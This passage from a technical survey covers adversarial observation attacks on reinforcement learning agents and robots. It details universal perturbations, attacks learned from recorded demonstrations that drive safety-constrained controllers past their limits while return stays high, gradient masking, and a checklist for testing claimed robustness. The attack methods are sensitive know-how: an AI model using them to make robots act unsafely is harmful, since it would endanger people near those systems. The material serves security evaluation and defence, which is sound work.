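| Walker Walk | 952 | 731 | 773–935 | 704 |
| Pong | 21 | 18 | 7–19 | 3 |
| Crafter | 10.1 | 7.1 | 8.1–9.1 | 7.1 |

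The fixed pattern cut the return by 23% on Walker Walk, 14% on Pong and 30% on the survival game Crafter. On Pong, UAP-O had reduced a DQN agent's score from 21 to −19.8 with about a ninth of this budget. The difference may be partly due to the simpler attack and its later start, at step 200 of 1,000. But the DreamerV3 agent also seems much harder to disrupt. Wang and colleagues suggest that its memory smooths out perturbations that change from frame to frame.

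That explanation fits the results on Walker Walk, where the fixed pattern beat all four per-frame attacks, since a pattern that never changes can keep pushing the agent's memory in the same direction. The explanation fits Pong less well, where MAD did far more damage than the fixed pattern. The Crafter result is inconclusive because the fixed pattern led three of the attacks by only one point, in a game that awards points for separate achievements.

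CIVA is a compromise between using one fixed pattern and computing a new one for every frame. The attacker first computes 600 ordinary perturbations that lower the critic's estimate, then finds the 32 patterns that best reproduce them. During the attack, the attacker uses the victim's gradient to decide how to mix these patterns for each frame.

This preparation also gives direct evidence of why a reused pattern can work. An image has 12,288 values, yet the 32 patterns accounted for more than 95% of the total squared size of the 600 perturbations. If the 600 perturbations had been unrelated random patterns, that share would have been less than 10%. The harmful changes in different frames evidently have a lot in common, although some of the overlap may come from the similarity of neighbouring frames. The choice of patterns also matters. When Wang and colleagues replaced the 32 patterns with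 random ones, the attack reduced return on Walker Walk by 7% instead of 26%.

A fixed pattern doesn't flicker, but it can still be easy to see. On Pong, it changed the image more than any other attack in the comparison, as measured by structural similarity. Because the pattern is the same in every frame, a defender who knows the average clean frame could recover roughly the whole pattern by subtracting that frame from the average attacked one.

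### Fixed patterns without the weights

The best evidence that a universal perturbation can work without the weights comes from Kalra and colleagues, who attacked robot policies trained by behaviour cloning, not reinforcement learning. Their attack sums the gradients of the policy's training loss over a set of demonstrations, then moves the perturbation a small step in the direction of the sign of that sum. It repeats this many times, keeping the perturbation within ε. Because the policies learned from demonstrations, the attacker can use the demonstrator's actions as labels instead of assuming that the victim's preferred action is correct.

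An attacker with access to the policy's weights could use one fixed pattern to cut the success rate of the recurrent policy LSTM-GMM from 0.95 to zero on the easy Lift task. The success rate of implicit behaviour cloning (IBC), which samples many possible actions and picks the one it scores best, fell only from 0.76 to 0.69. Kalra and colleagues suggest that IBC has some protection against a fixed change because it learns by comparing good actions with bad ones. Diffusion Policy also chooses actions through a random process, but the same altered image influences every step of that process, so the errors can add up. Its success rate under attack varied widely across the three random seeds.

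An attacker can also compute the pattern on a different policy, called a surrogate, and then needs neither the victim's weights nor any computation during the attack. On the difficult Square task, LSTM-GMM succeeded 41% of the time under random noise. Patterns computed on the other four algorithms reduced this to 0–4%. One of the four, IBC, never succeeded at Square even without an attack, so a surrogate doesn't have to be good at the task to produce a harmful pattern. But the IBC patterns had almost no effect on Vanilla BC, which succeeded 63% of the time under them and 64% under noise.

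## Attacks learned from recorded demonstrations

The attacks described so far aim to lower the victim's return or change its actions. A controller trained to respect a safety limit can also fail by breaking that limit, sometimes while still doing its task well. Fan and colleagues designed an attack to cause this failure, using recordings of 20 safe episodes and no queries to the victim.

The attacker also needs a training environment that matches the victim's and gives the same task rewards. This is the simulator if the robot is simulated, but for a real robot the attacker would need an accurate simulation or a second robot to practise on. Unlike the demonstrations that Yamabe and colleagues use, the recordings don't show the behaviour the attacker wants.

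### Safety cost as a measure of damage

Safe reinforcement learning gives the agent a cost as well as a reward at each step. The cost might be 1 whenever a robot exceeds a speed limit and 0 otherwise. The agent learns to maximise its return while keeping its expected total cost below a threshold κ. Many of the victims in this section learned with PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. It raises λ when the agent's total cost is above κ and lowers it when the total is below κ.

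In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) measure an attack on a safe reinforcement learning agent by its effectiveness (the increase in total cost) and its stealthiness (the change in return). They call an attack stealthy if the return doesn't fall, because a sharp drop in performance could alert the operator.

An attack can be both effective and stealthy because a safety limit usually stops the agent from earning more reward. For example, a robot rewarded for speed would earn more if it ignored the speed limit. By definition, any policy that earns more than the best safe policy breaks the limit, so an attacker can make an optimal safe agent unsafe by raising its return. The best safe policy also tends to operate right at the limit, which leaves no margin for error.

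Liu, Guo and colleagues turned this into two attacks. Max-cost searches for a false observation s̃ within the budget that makes the victim choose an action with a high expected future cost, and Max-reward does the same for expected future reward. Both attacks use the victim's policy and its critics, so they are white-box. The table gives average return and cost for PPO-Lagrangian victims, with budgets of 0.05 for the cars and 0.025 for the other robots.

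| Task | Return, no attack | Cost, no attack | Return, Max-cost | Cost, Max-cost | Return, Max-reward | Cost, Max-reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 0.2 | 625 | 184 | 625 | 184 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 0.0 | 340 | 79 | 359 | 79 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 1.3 | 693 | 66 | 714 | 121 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 1.3 | 248 | 39 | 296 | 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 4.6 | 153 | 24 | 122 | 20 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 4.5 | 186 | 67 | 232 | 81 |

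Max-reward raised the victim's return in four of the six tasks, while the victim's cost rose from near zero to between 79 and 184. An operator who watched only the return on Car-Run would think the car had improved.

Max-reward also caused clearly higher costs than Max-cost in three tasks. If Max-cost truly maximised cost, no other attack could cause more, so the victim's cost critic must be an imperfect guide. A likely reason is that a well-trained safe agent rarely breaks its cost limit, which gives the critic few violations to learn from.

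Attacks that aim to reduce reward can leave the victim's behavior safe. MAD, which only tries to change the victim's action, lowered the return but did little to raise the cost, and on Car-Circle it raised the cost less than random noise did. A robot that slows down or stops gets less reward but may stay well within its safety limits. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jiang, Liu and Kong, 2026) gives the similar example of a self-driving car, which such an attack may delay without causing a collision.

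Total cost can be misleading too, because some episodes end early when the robot falls or crashes. If an episode lasts up to 250 steps and each unsafe step costs 1, a car that leaves its lane at step 100 and stays out of it until the end has a total cost of 150. A car that leaves at the same step but crashes 30 steps later has a total cost of only 30. Dividing by episode length doesn't correct this, since the first car was unsafe for 60% of its steps and the second for 23%. Early endings may also explain the results for Drone-Circle, where Max-cost reduced the return by 78% but produced a cost of only 24, less than the 29 from a version of MAD that left most of the return intact. Researchers therefore need to report how episodes end as well as their total cost.

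### Inferring the safety limit from recordings

An attacker who wants to break a safety limit has to know what the limit is. Jiang and colleagues assume that the attacker is given the rule as a formula in signal temporal logic. The formula gives each episode a score that is positive if the robot obeyed the rule and negative if it didn't. For a speed limit of 2.5 metres per second, the score is 2.5 minus the highest speed reached. Jiang and colleagues train an adversary to satisfy the reverse of the rule. A newer attack by Fan and colleagues, from the same group, infers the rule from recordings instead.

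The method for doing this is inverse constrained reinforcement learning. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a way to help agents behave safely when nobody can write the rules down, with uses in driving, robot control and sports analytics. In their example, an agent crossing a grid first takes the shortest path to the goal, but the expert in the recordings took a detour. The method infers that the part of the grid the expert avoided is forbidden. It then finds the best path that stays out of this area, compares it with the expert's, and repeats until the two match.

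The comparison works only if the attacker knows the task rewards, which show what the expert was trying to achieve. If recordings show a robot running at 2.5 metres per second, there may be a speed limit, or the robot may have no reason to go faster. If the attacker knows that the task rewards speed, a limit becomes the natural explanation.

Fan and colleagues adapted a method from Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, which sets two learners against each other. One trains a policy π to maximise

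J(π, r) − λ · J(π, c)

where J(π, r) is the policy's expected total reward and J(π, c) is its expected total under the current guess c at the constraint. The other changes c to maximise

J(π, c) − J(π_E, c)

where π_E is the expert's policy. The second learner therefore gives high scores to whatever the reward-seeking policy does and the expert doesn't. In the attack, the expert's side of the comparison comes from the 20 safe recordings, and the other side comes from episodes that the attacker's own policy plays in the training environment.

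Kim and colleagues prove that this process eventually produces a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and is nearly as safe. The guarantee doesn't extend to the constraint itself. Two constraints that differ only in places the expert never visits fit the recordings equally well, and a constraint learned from recordings of a single task tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do. In one test, a simulated ant had to navigate a maze in ten different tasks. A constraint learned from one task included imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten. Learning from recordings of all ten tasks recovered most of the real maze.

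Learned constraints that forbid safe behaviour stop a robot from doing useful things, and they make an attacker waste budget. If the recorded car always drove slightly to the right of the lane's centre, the learned score may treat the left half of the lane as dangerous, and the attack will then steer the victim there without causing a real violation. Simple rules are easier to recover. When Kim and colleagues restricted the constraint to a linear function of speed or position, it converged to the true limit.

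### Following the gradient to a false observation

The learned score tells the attacker which states are dangerous, but the attacker can't move the robot there directly. It can only show the robot a false observation and let the robot's own response do the damage. The attack therefore combines three learned parts:

- **The constraint score ψ** is high for states that the safe recordings avoid.
- **The dynamics model f** predicts the next state from the current state and action. The attacker trains it on the recorded transitions.
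- **The surrogate policy π̂** comes from the same process as the score and stands in for the victim.

The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, within the budget, that raises

ψ( f( s, π̂(s + δ) ) )

The surrogate receives the false observation s + δ and chooses an action. The dynamics model applies this action to the true state s, and the score rates the result. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to δ is

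(∂π̂/∂s)ᵀ · (∂f/∂a)ᵀ · ∇ψ(s′)

where a is the action and s′ the predicted next state. Reading from the right, ∇ψ gives the most dangerous direction for the robot to move in, ∂f/∂a gives the change in action that would move it that way, and ∂π̂/∂s gives the change in observation that should produce that action.

For example, suppose a car must stay within 2 metres of the centre of its lane and is now 1.8 metres to the right of it. A bend in the road pushes the car 0.9 metres further right at each step, and the controller steers it back by half its observed distance from the centre. Without an attack, the two cancel and the car stays at 1.8 metres. The score rises as the car moves right, and the controller corrects less when the observed distance is smaller, so the attacker follows the gradient by reporting a smaller distance. If the budget allows an error of 0.5 metres, the observed distance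 is 1.3 metres and the controller corrects by only 0.65, so the car ends the step at 2.05 metres, outside its limit. If the attack continues, the car settles at 2.3 metres.

The dynamics model is an important improvement on the first version of the attack, which Fan and colleagues posted in February 2026 and revised in October. In the February version, the perturbation followed the gradient of ψ(s, π(s)), which rates the false observation as if it were the robot's true state. In the lane example, this attack would make the car appear further right than it is, at 2.3 metres. The controller would then steer harder to the left and finish the step at 1.55 metres, safer than before. The February version's bound on the damage has a related flaw, because its proof assumes that the change in the victim's action hardly affects the score, although an observation attack can do harm only by changing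 that action.

A dynamics model learned from recordings can misjudge the effect of actions if the recorded controller always responds to a state in the same way, because the recordings never show what another action would have done there. In the lane example, the true rule is that the next position equals the current position plus the steering plus 0.9. Since the steering is always minus half the position, a model that ignores the steering and predicts half the position plus 0.9 fits the recordings just as well. For that model, ∂f/∂a is zero, so the attacker's whole gradient is zero too. Random variation in the recorded actions would solve the problem, as would transitions from the attacker's own training, where its policy tries many actions.

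The attack also resembles Max-cost but has a shorter horizon. Max-cost uses the victim's critic to estimate the cost of an action over the rest of the episode, while ψ rates only the next state. An attacker who looks only one step ahead may miss an action that seems harmless now but makes a later violation unavoidable.

### Results in simulation

The October tests covered four tasks in the Bullet physics simulator and one map in the driving simulator MetaDrive, with three budgets for each victim. The attack caused a higher cost than every baseline with the same access in 12 of these 15 conditions. In 7 of those 12, it also beat reference attacks that used the victim's reward and cost critics.

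The February version shows more clearly how large such costs can be, although it used the older attack and 100 recorded episodes instead of 20. The table shows the average cost per episode at the largest budget for each task. All the other attacks in the table had access to the victim's gradients or critics.

| Task | Safety limit | Budget | Cost, no attack | Cost, demonstration attack | Cost, other attacks |
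|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Position | stay on one side of a line | 0.1 | 78 | about 500 | below 150 |
| Ant-Velocity | speed | 0.1 | 24 | above 65 | below 40 |
| BallRun | speed and boundary | 0.2 | 146 | about 180 | about 180 for Max-cost |
| BallCircle | boundary | 0.2 | 0 | about 70 | lower |

Some of these victims were unsafe even without an attack. The Ant-Velocity agent already exceeded its cost limit of 20. The BallRun agent had a cost of 146 in every unattacked episode, and the attack raised it by about 23%. The Ant-Position agent's unattacked cost had a standard deviation of 153 across episodes, so a few bad episodes probably account for most of its average. BallCircle provides the clearest evidence of the attack's effect, because its agent had no violations before the attack.

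The BallCircle surrogate, however, was a poor copy of the victim. It earned a return of 534 with a cost of 118, while the victim earned 92 with no cost. Fan and colleagues attribute the surrogates' higher costs to recordings they had not filtered for safety, but that can't be the explanation on BallCircle, where the recorded agent never broke the limit. The learned constraint must have failed to rule out some dangerous behaviour that earns high reward. The attack still raised the victim's cost to about 70, which could mean that a rough surrogate is enough or that the victim was vulnerable to almost any disturbance. The February comparison did not test matched random noise, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

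The learned constraint did not work well as a replacement for the true one in a Max-cost attack either. On BallRun, it produced costs of 133 to 156, below the unattacked cost at three of the four budgets. On Ant-Position, it produced costs of 42 to 68, again below the unattacked average. But even with the true constraint, Max-cost produced costs of only 66 to 88 on that task, no better than chance variation would explain. Liu, Guo and colleagues had raised an agent's cost from 0.2 to 184 with an attack also called Max-cost. If the October reference attacks were similarly weak, beating them in seven conditions is little evidence that the demonstration attack comes close to a strong white-box attack.

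Return was a poor warning sign in these tests too. On Bullet's DroneRun task, the drone's return under the October attack was 829 at the smallest budget and 964 at the largest, so a stronger attack made the drone appear to perform better. Both returns were below the 1,137 the drone earned without an attack, so this attack was not stealthy in the sense that Liu, Guo and colleagues use. An operator who knew the normal return could have noticed it.

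### Recordings of a different controller

Fan and colleagues repeated the attack with recordings of a different safe controller for the same task. Across 33 conditions, the median ratio between the resulting cost and the original attack's cost was 1.03. If that result holds up, keeping the victim's recordings secret gives an operator little protection when other safe recordings of the same task are available.

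But a ratio near 1 would also appear if the recordings made no difference to the attack. In the same 33 conditions, the attack based on the victim's own recordings beat random noise in only 19, and an attack no better than noise would win about 16 or 17 by chance. In the other 14 conditions, the attack had no advantage over noise to lose, so they can't be used to test whether one controller's recordings can replace another's. The median also doesn't show how much the ratio varied. A better test would use only the conditions in which the victim's own recordings clearly beat noise, then measure how much of that advantage remains with another controller's recordings.

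The swap could still plausibly work. A safety limit belongs to the task, so any controller that obeys it while pursuing the same reward should reveal much the same constraint, and a robot's dynamics don't depend on who controls it. Only the surrogate policy is specific to the victim. Swapped recordings should weaken the attack most there, because two safe controllers can respond quite differently to a small change in an observation.

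*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) provides suitable public recordings for three families of simulated environments, including MetaDrive, so that researchers can train safe agents without running the simulators. Fan and colleagues argue that releasing such data also helps attackers. However, datasets made for training safe agents normally include the cost of every step, which would let an attacker learn the safety limit directly. Inferring the limit from behaviour matters more for recordings without cost labels, such as an ordinary log of a robot at work.

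### A physical robot

Fan and colleagues also attacked a physical robot driving on a track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 driving segments under their attack, and in none under random noise. The attack differs from noise much more clearly here than in the swap experiment. This measure also avoids the problem with total cost, because leaving the track counts as a failure however soon it ends the segment.

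The sample is only 19 segments. If they were independent, 17 failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 67% to 99%. Segments driven by the same robot on the same track are probably not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. Even so, chance is not a credible explanation for the difference between the attack and noise.

In a further comparison, the demonstration attack depended less on access to the victim than a standard attack did. With access, the standard attack caused a mean performance loss of 83.9%, slightly more than the demonstration attack's 81.9%. Without access, the losses fell to 34.7% for the standard attack and 65.2% for the demonstration attack. These are about 41% and 80% of their respective losses with access.

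The structure of the gradient may explain this difference. Replacing the victim with a surrogate changes ∂π̂/∂s but not the score or the dynamics model, so the attacker still knows where to push the robot and which action would take it there. An attack that only tries to change the victim's action gets its direction entirely from the policy network, so using a surrogate weakens it more.

The physical robot compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, its encoded observation. The attacker changed these numbers before they reached the policy and left the image unaltered. In practice, this requires access to the robot's software between the encoder and the policy. An attacker who could change only the image would have to find one that the encoder turns into the desired numbers, and such an image may not exist within the perturbation budget.

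## Transfer and black-box attacks as tests of defended agents

Most of the victims discussed so far had no defence against observation attacks. Researchers often test defences with white-box attacks because they reasonably expect an attacker with more access to do more damage. But a defence can make white-box attacks fail without making the agent any harder to fool. Attacks that don't use the victim's weights can reveal this, so they are also useful for testing defences.

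### Gradient masking

FGSM and PGD need a gradient to determine which way to move the input. In gradient masking, a defence makes this gradient useless to the attacker, although harmful perturbations still exist within the budget.

The linear Pong policy from earlier sections shows how easily this can happen. When the policy assigns "up" a probability of 90%, its score is 2.2, and a white-box perturbation with ε = 0.01 lowers the score enough to make "down" more probable. If the defender multiplies every score by 100, an agent that always takes the more probable action behaves exactly as before, so it is just as vulnerable. But the probability of "up" is now so close to 1 that the gradient of FGSM's loss at each pixel is below 10⁻⁹⁵. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so FGSM leaves the frame unchanged. A surrogate without the multiplication would still give the right direction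 for the perturbation.

A white-box attacker who noticed the zeros could also succeed by dividing the scores by 100. Masking therefore blocks only a particular way of using the weights. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers whose designers claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, while staying within the limits each defence's designers had set for the attacker.

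Gradient masking can also arise by accident. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) reports that image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning resisted PGD but not transfer attacks. The training made gradients smaller and their directions unstable, but harmful perturbations still existed. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always have this effect, since FGSM easily fools undefended Atari agents.

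### Comparing black-box and white-box attacks

An attacker with the agent's weights can also run any black-box attack, so the best white-box attack must do at least as much damage as the best black-box attack with the same objective and budget. If a black-box attack does more damage in an experiment, the experiment didn't use the best white-box attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes this result as strong evidence of gradient masking in image classifiers. Other warning signs are a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, and a larger budget that doesn't make the attack more successful.

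For reinforcement learning agents, these signs can appear without any masking. SEBA beat PGD on undefended robots, probably in part because SEBA aims to reduce long-run reward. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that even random noise can beat a gradient attack. With three of six agents under attack in a simulated manipulation task, noise raised one team's safety cost from 66 to 129, while the white-box attack MAD, which doesn't target safety, raised it to 98.

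A larger budget can also seem to do less harm. In Fan and colleagues' tests on DroneCircle, the demonstration attack caused an average total cost of 55 at ε = 0.05 but 43 at ε = 0.10. The drone was unsafe in a larger share of steps as the budget grew, but more of its episodes ended early.

A better test for masking is to compare the attacks on the same recorded frames and count how often each changes the victim's action. This removes the effects of planning and of episodes ending early. If a transferred perturbation changes the action in many frames where PGD fails, PGD is probably missing perturbations that exist.

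### Why a failed transfer attack proves little

A successful transfer attack refutes a claim that an agent is robust at that perturbation budget, but a failed one may only mean that the surrogate was poor. Yu and Sun's Pong agent, for example, had no defence but was barely affected by transferred perturbations. A useless defence added to that agent would have seemed to work if it were tested only with transfer attacks.

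A failed transfer attack is more informative if researchers first show that the same perturbations work on an undefended version of the agent. Carlini and colleagues also recommend using a surrogate as similar as possible to the defended model. The undefended version is a good choice because its gradients are usually intact. Perturbations that fool several surrogates at once are more likely to transfer.

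Query attacks can fail because randomness in the agent's choices makes its responses harder to compare. They can also fail for lack of information, since most of the query attacks described earlier need more than an Atari agent's chosen action. Some attacks on classifiers need only the chosen class. A defence is less likely to block these by accident, but they take many more queries.

### Visual Foresight and fixed patterns

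The Visual Foresight defence uses a separate network to predict the current frame from earlier frames and the agent's actions. If the policy responds very differently to the predicted and observed frames, the defence flags an attack and the agent takes the action chosen for the predicted frame. The earlier frames may also contain perturbations, but *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017) argues that these perturbations barely affect the predictor because the attacker designed them to fool the policy.

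Tekgul and colleagues tested this defence on a DQN agent playing Pong, alongside an agent with state-adversarial (SA) training (explained below). All the agents scored 21 without an attack. The table shows their average scores over ten episodes. FGSM computes a new perturbation at every step, while the other attacks reuse a single one.

| Budget | Defence | FGSM | OSFW | UAP-S | UAP-O | OSFW(U) |
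|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | None | −21.0 | −20.0 | −21.0 | −19.8 | −21.0 |
| 0.01 | Visual Foresight | 21.0 | −19.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −21.0 |
| 0.01 | SA training | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 0.02 | Visual Foresight | 21.0 | −19.7 | 9.4 | 5.3 | −20.5 |
| 0.02 | SA training | −14.6 | −20.5 | −20.6 | −20.6 | −21.0 |
| 0.05 | Visual Foresight | 21.0 | −20.0 | 7.6 | −14.1 | −21.0 |
| 0.05 | SA training | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.6 | −20.6 | −21.0 |

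With Visual Foresight, the agent kept a perfect score under FGSM at every budget but lost every point to the universal perturbation OSFW(U) at ε = 0.01. An attacker who can choose a new perturbation at every step can also use the same one each time, so the FGSM result can't be the worst case. Similar reasoning applies when a black-box attack beats a white-box one, although all five attacks here use the victim's weights.

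FGSM reduced the same agent's score to −21 without the defence, so the policy's own gradient is effective for attacking the undefended agent. FGSM failed against the defence because it did not target the predictor or the comparison between frames. An adaptive attack, which is designed around the defence, would have to fool the policy, the predictor and the comparison at the same time.

A fixed pattern may do this without being designed to. A frame predictor probably learns to copy whatever stays still on the screen, including the pattern. The predicted and observed frames would then mislead the policy in the same way, and the comparison would show little difference. Looking for the pattern in the predicted frames would test this explanation. The size of the perturbation probably also matters. OSFW and OSFW(U) change almost every pixel by the full ε, while UAP-S and UAP-O make smaller changes,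 which fits their weaker results.

On Freeway, the agent with Visual Foresight scored 32.6 under FGSM at ε = 0.02 but only 4.4 under OSFW(U) and 1.1 under OSFW.

Tekgul and colleagues propose a detector, AD³, that monitors actions instead of frames. In normal play, some actions follow others at fairly stable rates, and an attack disrupts these rates. AD³ detected all the perturbations in their study. Detection doesn't restore the agent's score, so they suggest combining it with other defences. An attacker who can choose the victim's actions, as in CopyCAT, could also try to keep the action sequence looking normal.

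### State-adversarial training and its budget

SA training makes the policy itself more stable. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* introduced it because simply training agents on attacked frames often made learning unstable or gave little protection. On Pong, that approach had raised the score under attack only from −21 to −5.

For a DQN, SA training adds a penalty for each state s in the training data:

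max( maxₐ,ŝ [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c )

Here a* is the agent's preferred action in the true state, a is any other action, and ŝ is any false observation in a chosen set B(s), usually all those within a given budget. The penalty is positive if some observation in the set makes another action score higher than a*. It reaches its minimum, −c, when a* scores at least c higher than every other action for every observation in the set. For policies that output probabilities, the penalty measures how much the false observations change those probabilities.

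A theorem supports this approach. The largest drop in expected discounted return, over all starting states, is at most

2 · ( 1 + γ / (1 − γ)² ) · R · D

where R is the largest reward in absolute size and D is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities, measured by total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the factor multiplying D is about 19,800. The discounted return can't fall by more than 200 in this case, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 1%. The theorem gives a good reason to keep the policy stable, but it doesn't guarantee much for a typical trained agent.

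The SA-trained Pong agent kept its perfect score under all five attacks at ε = 0.01 but lost badly under all five at 0.02. Whether this refutes the defence depends on B(s), the set of perturbations allowed in training. If B(s) included perturbations of 0.02, the agent failed against perturbations it was trained to withstand. If B(s) was smaller, the result shows the limit of its protection. Carlini and colleagues consider an attack outside a defence's stated limits useful research but not a break of the defence.

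There is little sign of gradient masking here, since FGSM, which relies directly on the gradient, reduced the score to −14.6 at ε = 0.02. The success at ε = 0.01 is real protection against attacks that ruined the undefended agent, but none of the five attacks is PGD or plans for long-run damage. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that earlier robust methods did not hold up against stronger attacks, notably adversaries trained by reinforcement learning.

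The limit also varies between games. On Freeway, the SA-trained agent still scored 29 to 30 at ε = 0.02 and about 21 at 0.05, but its normal score was 30, compared with 34 for the undefended agent. Some loss may be unavoidable. The paper on SA training gives a three-state example in which the policy that is best without an attack earns nothing under attack, while a policy that acts at random still earns some reward.

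### Defended safety controllers

Fan and colleagues also tested their demonstration attack on six defended versions of PPO-Lagrangian controllers released by Liu, Guo and colleagues. Three learned under perturbations from the Max-reward attack, the Max-cost attack or uniform random noise. The other three used the kl, klmc and klmr versions of SA training. The table shows the average safety cost per episode at ε = 0.10.

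| Controller | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Trained against Max-reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Trained against Max-cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Trained on random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| SA training, kl | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| SA training, klmc | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| SA training, klmr | 31.3 | 13.8 | excluded |

On CarCircle, training under perturbations mostly protected these three controllers against random noise, which caused costs of only 0.1 to 15, compared with 48 for the undefended controller. The demonstration attack still caused costs of 65 to 72, so testing with noise alone would have made the defences look far better than they were. Carlini and colleagues give the extreme example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion, where a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding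 a failure.

The undefended figure of 65.6 on DroneRun is a poor baseline for the apparent finding that training under perturbations made the controllers less safe, because the demonstration attack did less damage than noise to the undefended controller. In a separate test at the same budget, noise caused a cost of 129, and a version of the attack using the victim's own gradients caused 267, so 65.6 greatly understates that controller's vulnerability. Each defence also has only one trained controller per task, so some of the differences may come from chance in training.

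*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that very strong attacks during training can make the task impossible to learn, while weak ones don't make the agent robust. This trade-off could help explain why protection was inconsistent in Fan and colleagues' tests.

The klmc version of SA training reduced the cost under black-box attack on CarCircle from 96.8 to 0.8. The same attack with access to the victim's gradients raised the cost to 7.5. Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation for these low costs, because the white-box attack did more damage than the black-box one, as expected, and both did little. The attacker's models also fitted the defended controllers about as well as the undefended ones. An attack that plans more than one step ahead might still do better.

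This protection came with a large loss of normal performance. On DroneRun, Fan and colleagues report that the SA-trained controller earned a return of 553 without an attack, compared with 1,137 for the undefended controller. They excluded the klmr controller on that task because it earned almost nothing. A drone that barely moves will rarely break a speed limit, even under attack.

Some of the protection may therefore come from cautious behaviour rather than stable responses to false observations. CarRun controllers trained with FOCOPS, another safe reinforcement learning algorithm, drove more slowly and received 7% to 15% less reward than the PPO-Lagrangian controller. At budgets up to 0.10, neither the demonstration attack nor its white-box version made them break the safety limit. At 0.20, the demonstration attack raised their safety costs to between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the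 PPO-Lagrangian controller. For some tasks, a wider safety margin may be a defence that requires less computation than SA training.

An attacker doesn't need new recordings to attack a defended controller. Attacks built from recordings of undefended controllers beat random noise in 40 of 54 tests on the defended ones. Fan and colleagues also tried adding noise or random behaviour to the recordings before release. On DroneCircle, this weakened the attack in 14 of 15 conditions, but it also made the recordings much less useful for training an imitator. On DroneRun, it often seemed to strengthen the attack, by up to 25 times at budgets of 0.10 or less. At those budgets, the original attack did less damage than random noise, so even a mediocre attack could have produced a large increase.

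### Image changes outside the guarantee

In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz tested agents robustly trained with either SA training or RADIAL, using simple image changes chosen without access to the agents' weights. RADIAL computes upper and lower bounds on each action's value within the perturbation budget and penalises overlaps that could change the agent's choice. The image changes included adjustments to brightness and contrast, blur, compression artefacts, small rotations, and shifts of one or two pixels.

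On BankHeist and Pong, nearly all of these changes had an impact between 0.80 and 1.00 on both types of agent, where 1 means the score fell to the game's minimum. The exception was blur on BankHeist, which had an impact of only 0.003 on the SA-trained agent.

Korkmaz goes further and concludes that robust training makes agents more fragile than ordinary training does. In this table of impacts, the undefended agents failed just as badly, with impacts of at least 0.96, so the evidence comes from a separate test that varied the strength of each change. Raising the brightness by 3.1 to 20 made the robustly trained agent fail almost completely but had a negligible effect on the undefended one. Korkmaz suggests that training against computed perturbations, which mostly add fine detail, leaves agents more vulnerable to broad changes such as brightness.

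A defender can reply that SA training and RADIAL are only claimed to keep an agent stable within a set budget. Moving a white ball by one pixel changes some pixels from black to white, which is far outside any budget in these studies. By Carlini and colleagues' rule, an agent's failure under such a change doesn't break the defence.

This reply is weaker for brightness changes. If Korkmaz's figures use the usual scale from 0 to 255, an increase of 3.1 changes every pixel by only about 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. A guarantee for ε = 0.02 would cover that change, but one for ε = 0.01 would not. Even if every result lies outside the guarantee, the agents are still unsuitable for use with a camera that might shift slightly. A defender can fairly claim that the agents are robust to small pixel changes, but not that they are robust in general.

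### Tests for a claim of robustness

Even a careful evaluation can miss a weakness. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen published defences for classifiers although their designers had tried adaptive attacks. Carlini and colleagues likewise warn that no checklist can guarantee a sound evaluation. Shared tools such as *RoAd-RL* (2026), a library and benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, could at least make it easier to compare defences under the same conditions. The results above suggest that a claim of robustness should pass the following tests:

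1. The designers state the budget, its scale and the budget used in training. They then raise the budget until the agent fails, since an attack that never succeeds is probably faulty.
2. White-box attacks target the complete system, including any detector or predictor. They include PGD with enough steps that doubling the number makes no difference, and an attack that aims to reduce long-run return or safety.
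3. Transfer attacks use both an undefended version of the agent and a separately trained copy with the same defence. The perturbations must first work on an undefended agent.
4. At least one query attack uses action values or probabilities, and another uses only the chosen action.
5. The agent also faces a fixed pattern and matched random noise. If the designers claim general robustness, they add changes in brightness, rotation and position.
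6. For each starting condition, the designers report the worst result over all the attacks. Averaging over attacks would hide the complete failure of Visual Foresight under OSFW(U).
7. Results cover several separately trained agents and include return without an attack, safety cost and how episodes end.

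## What an attacker can reach in a deployed agent

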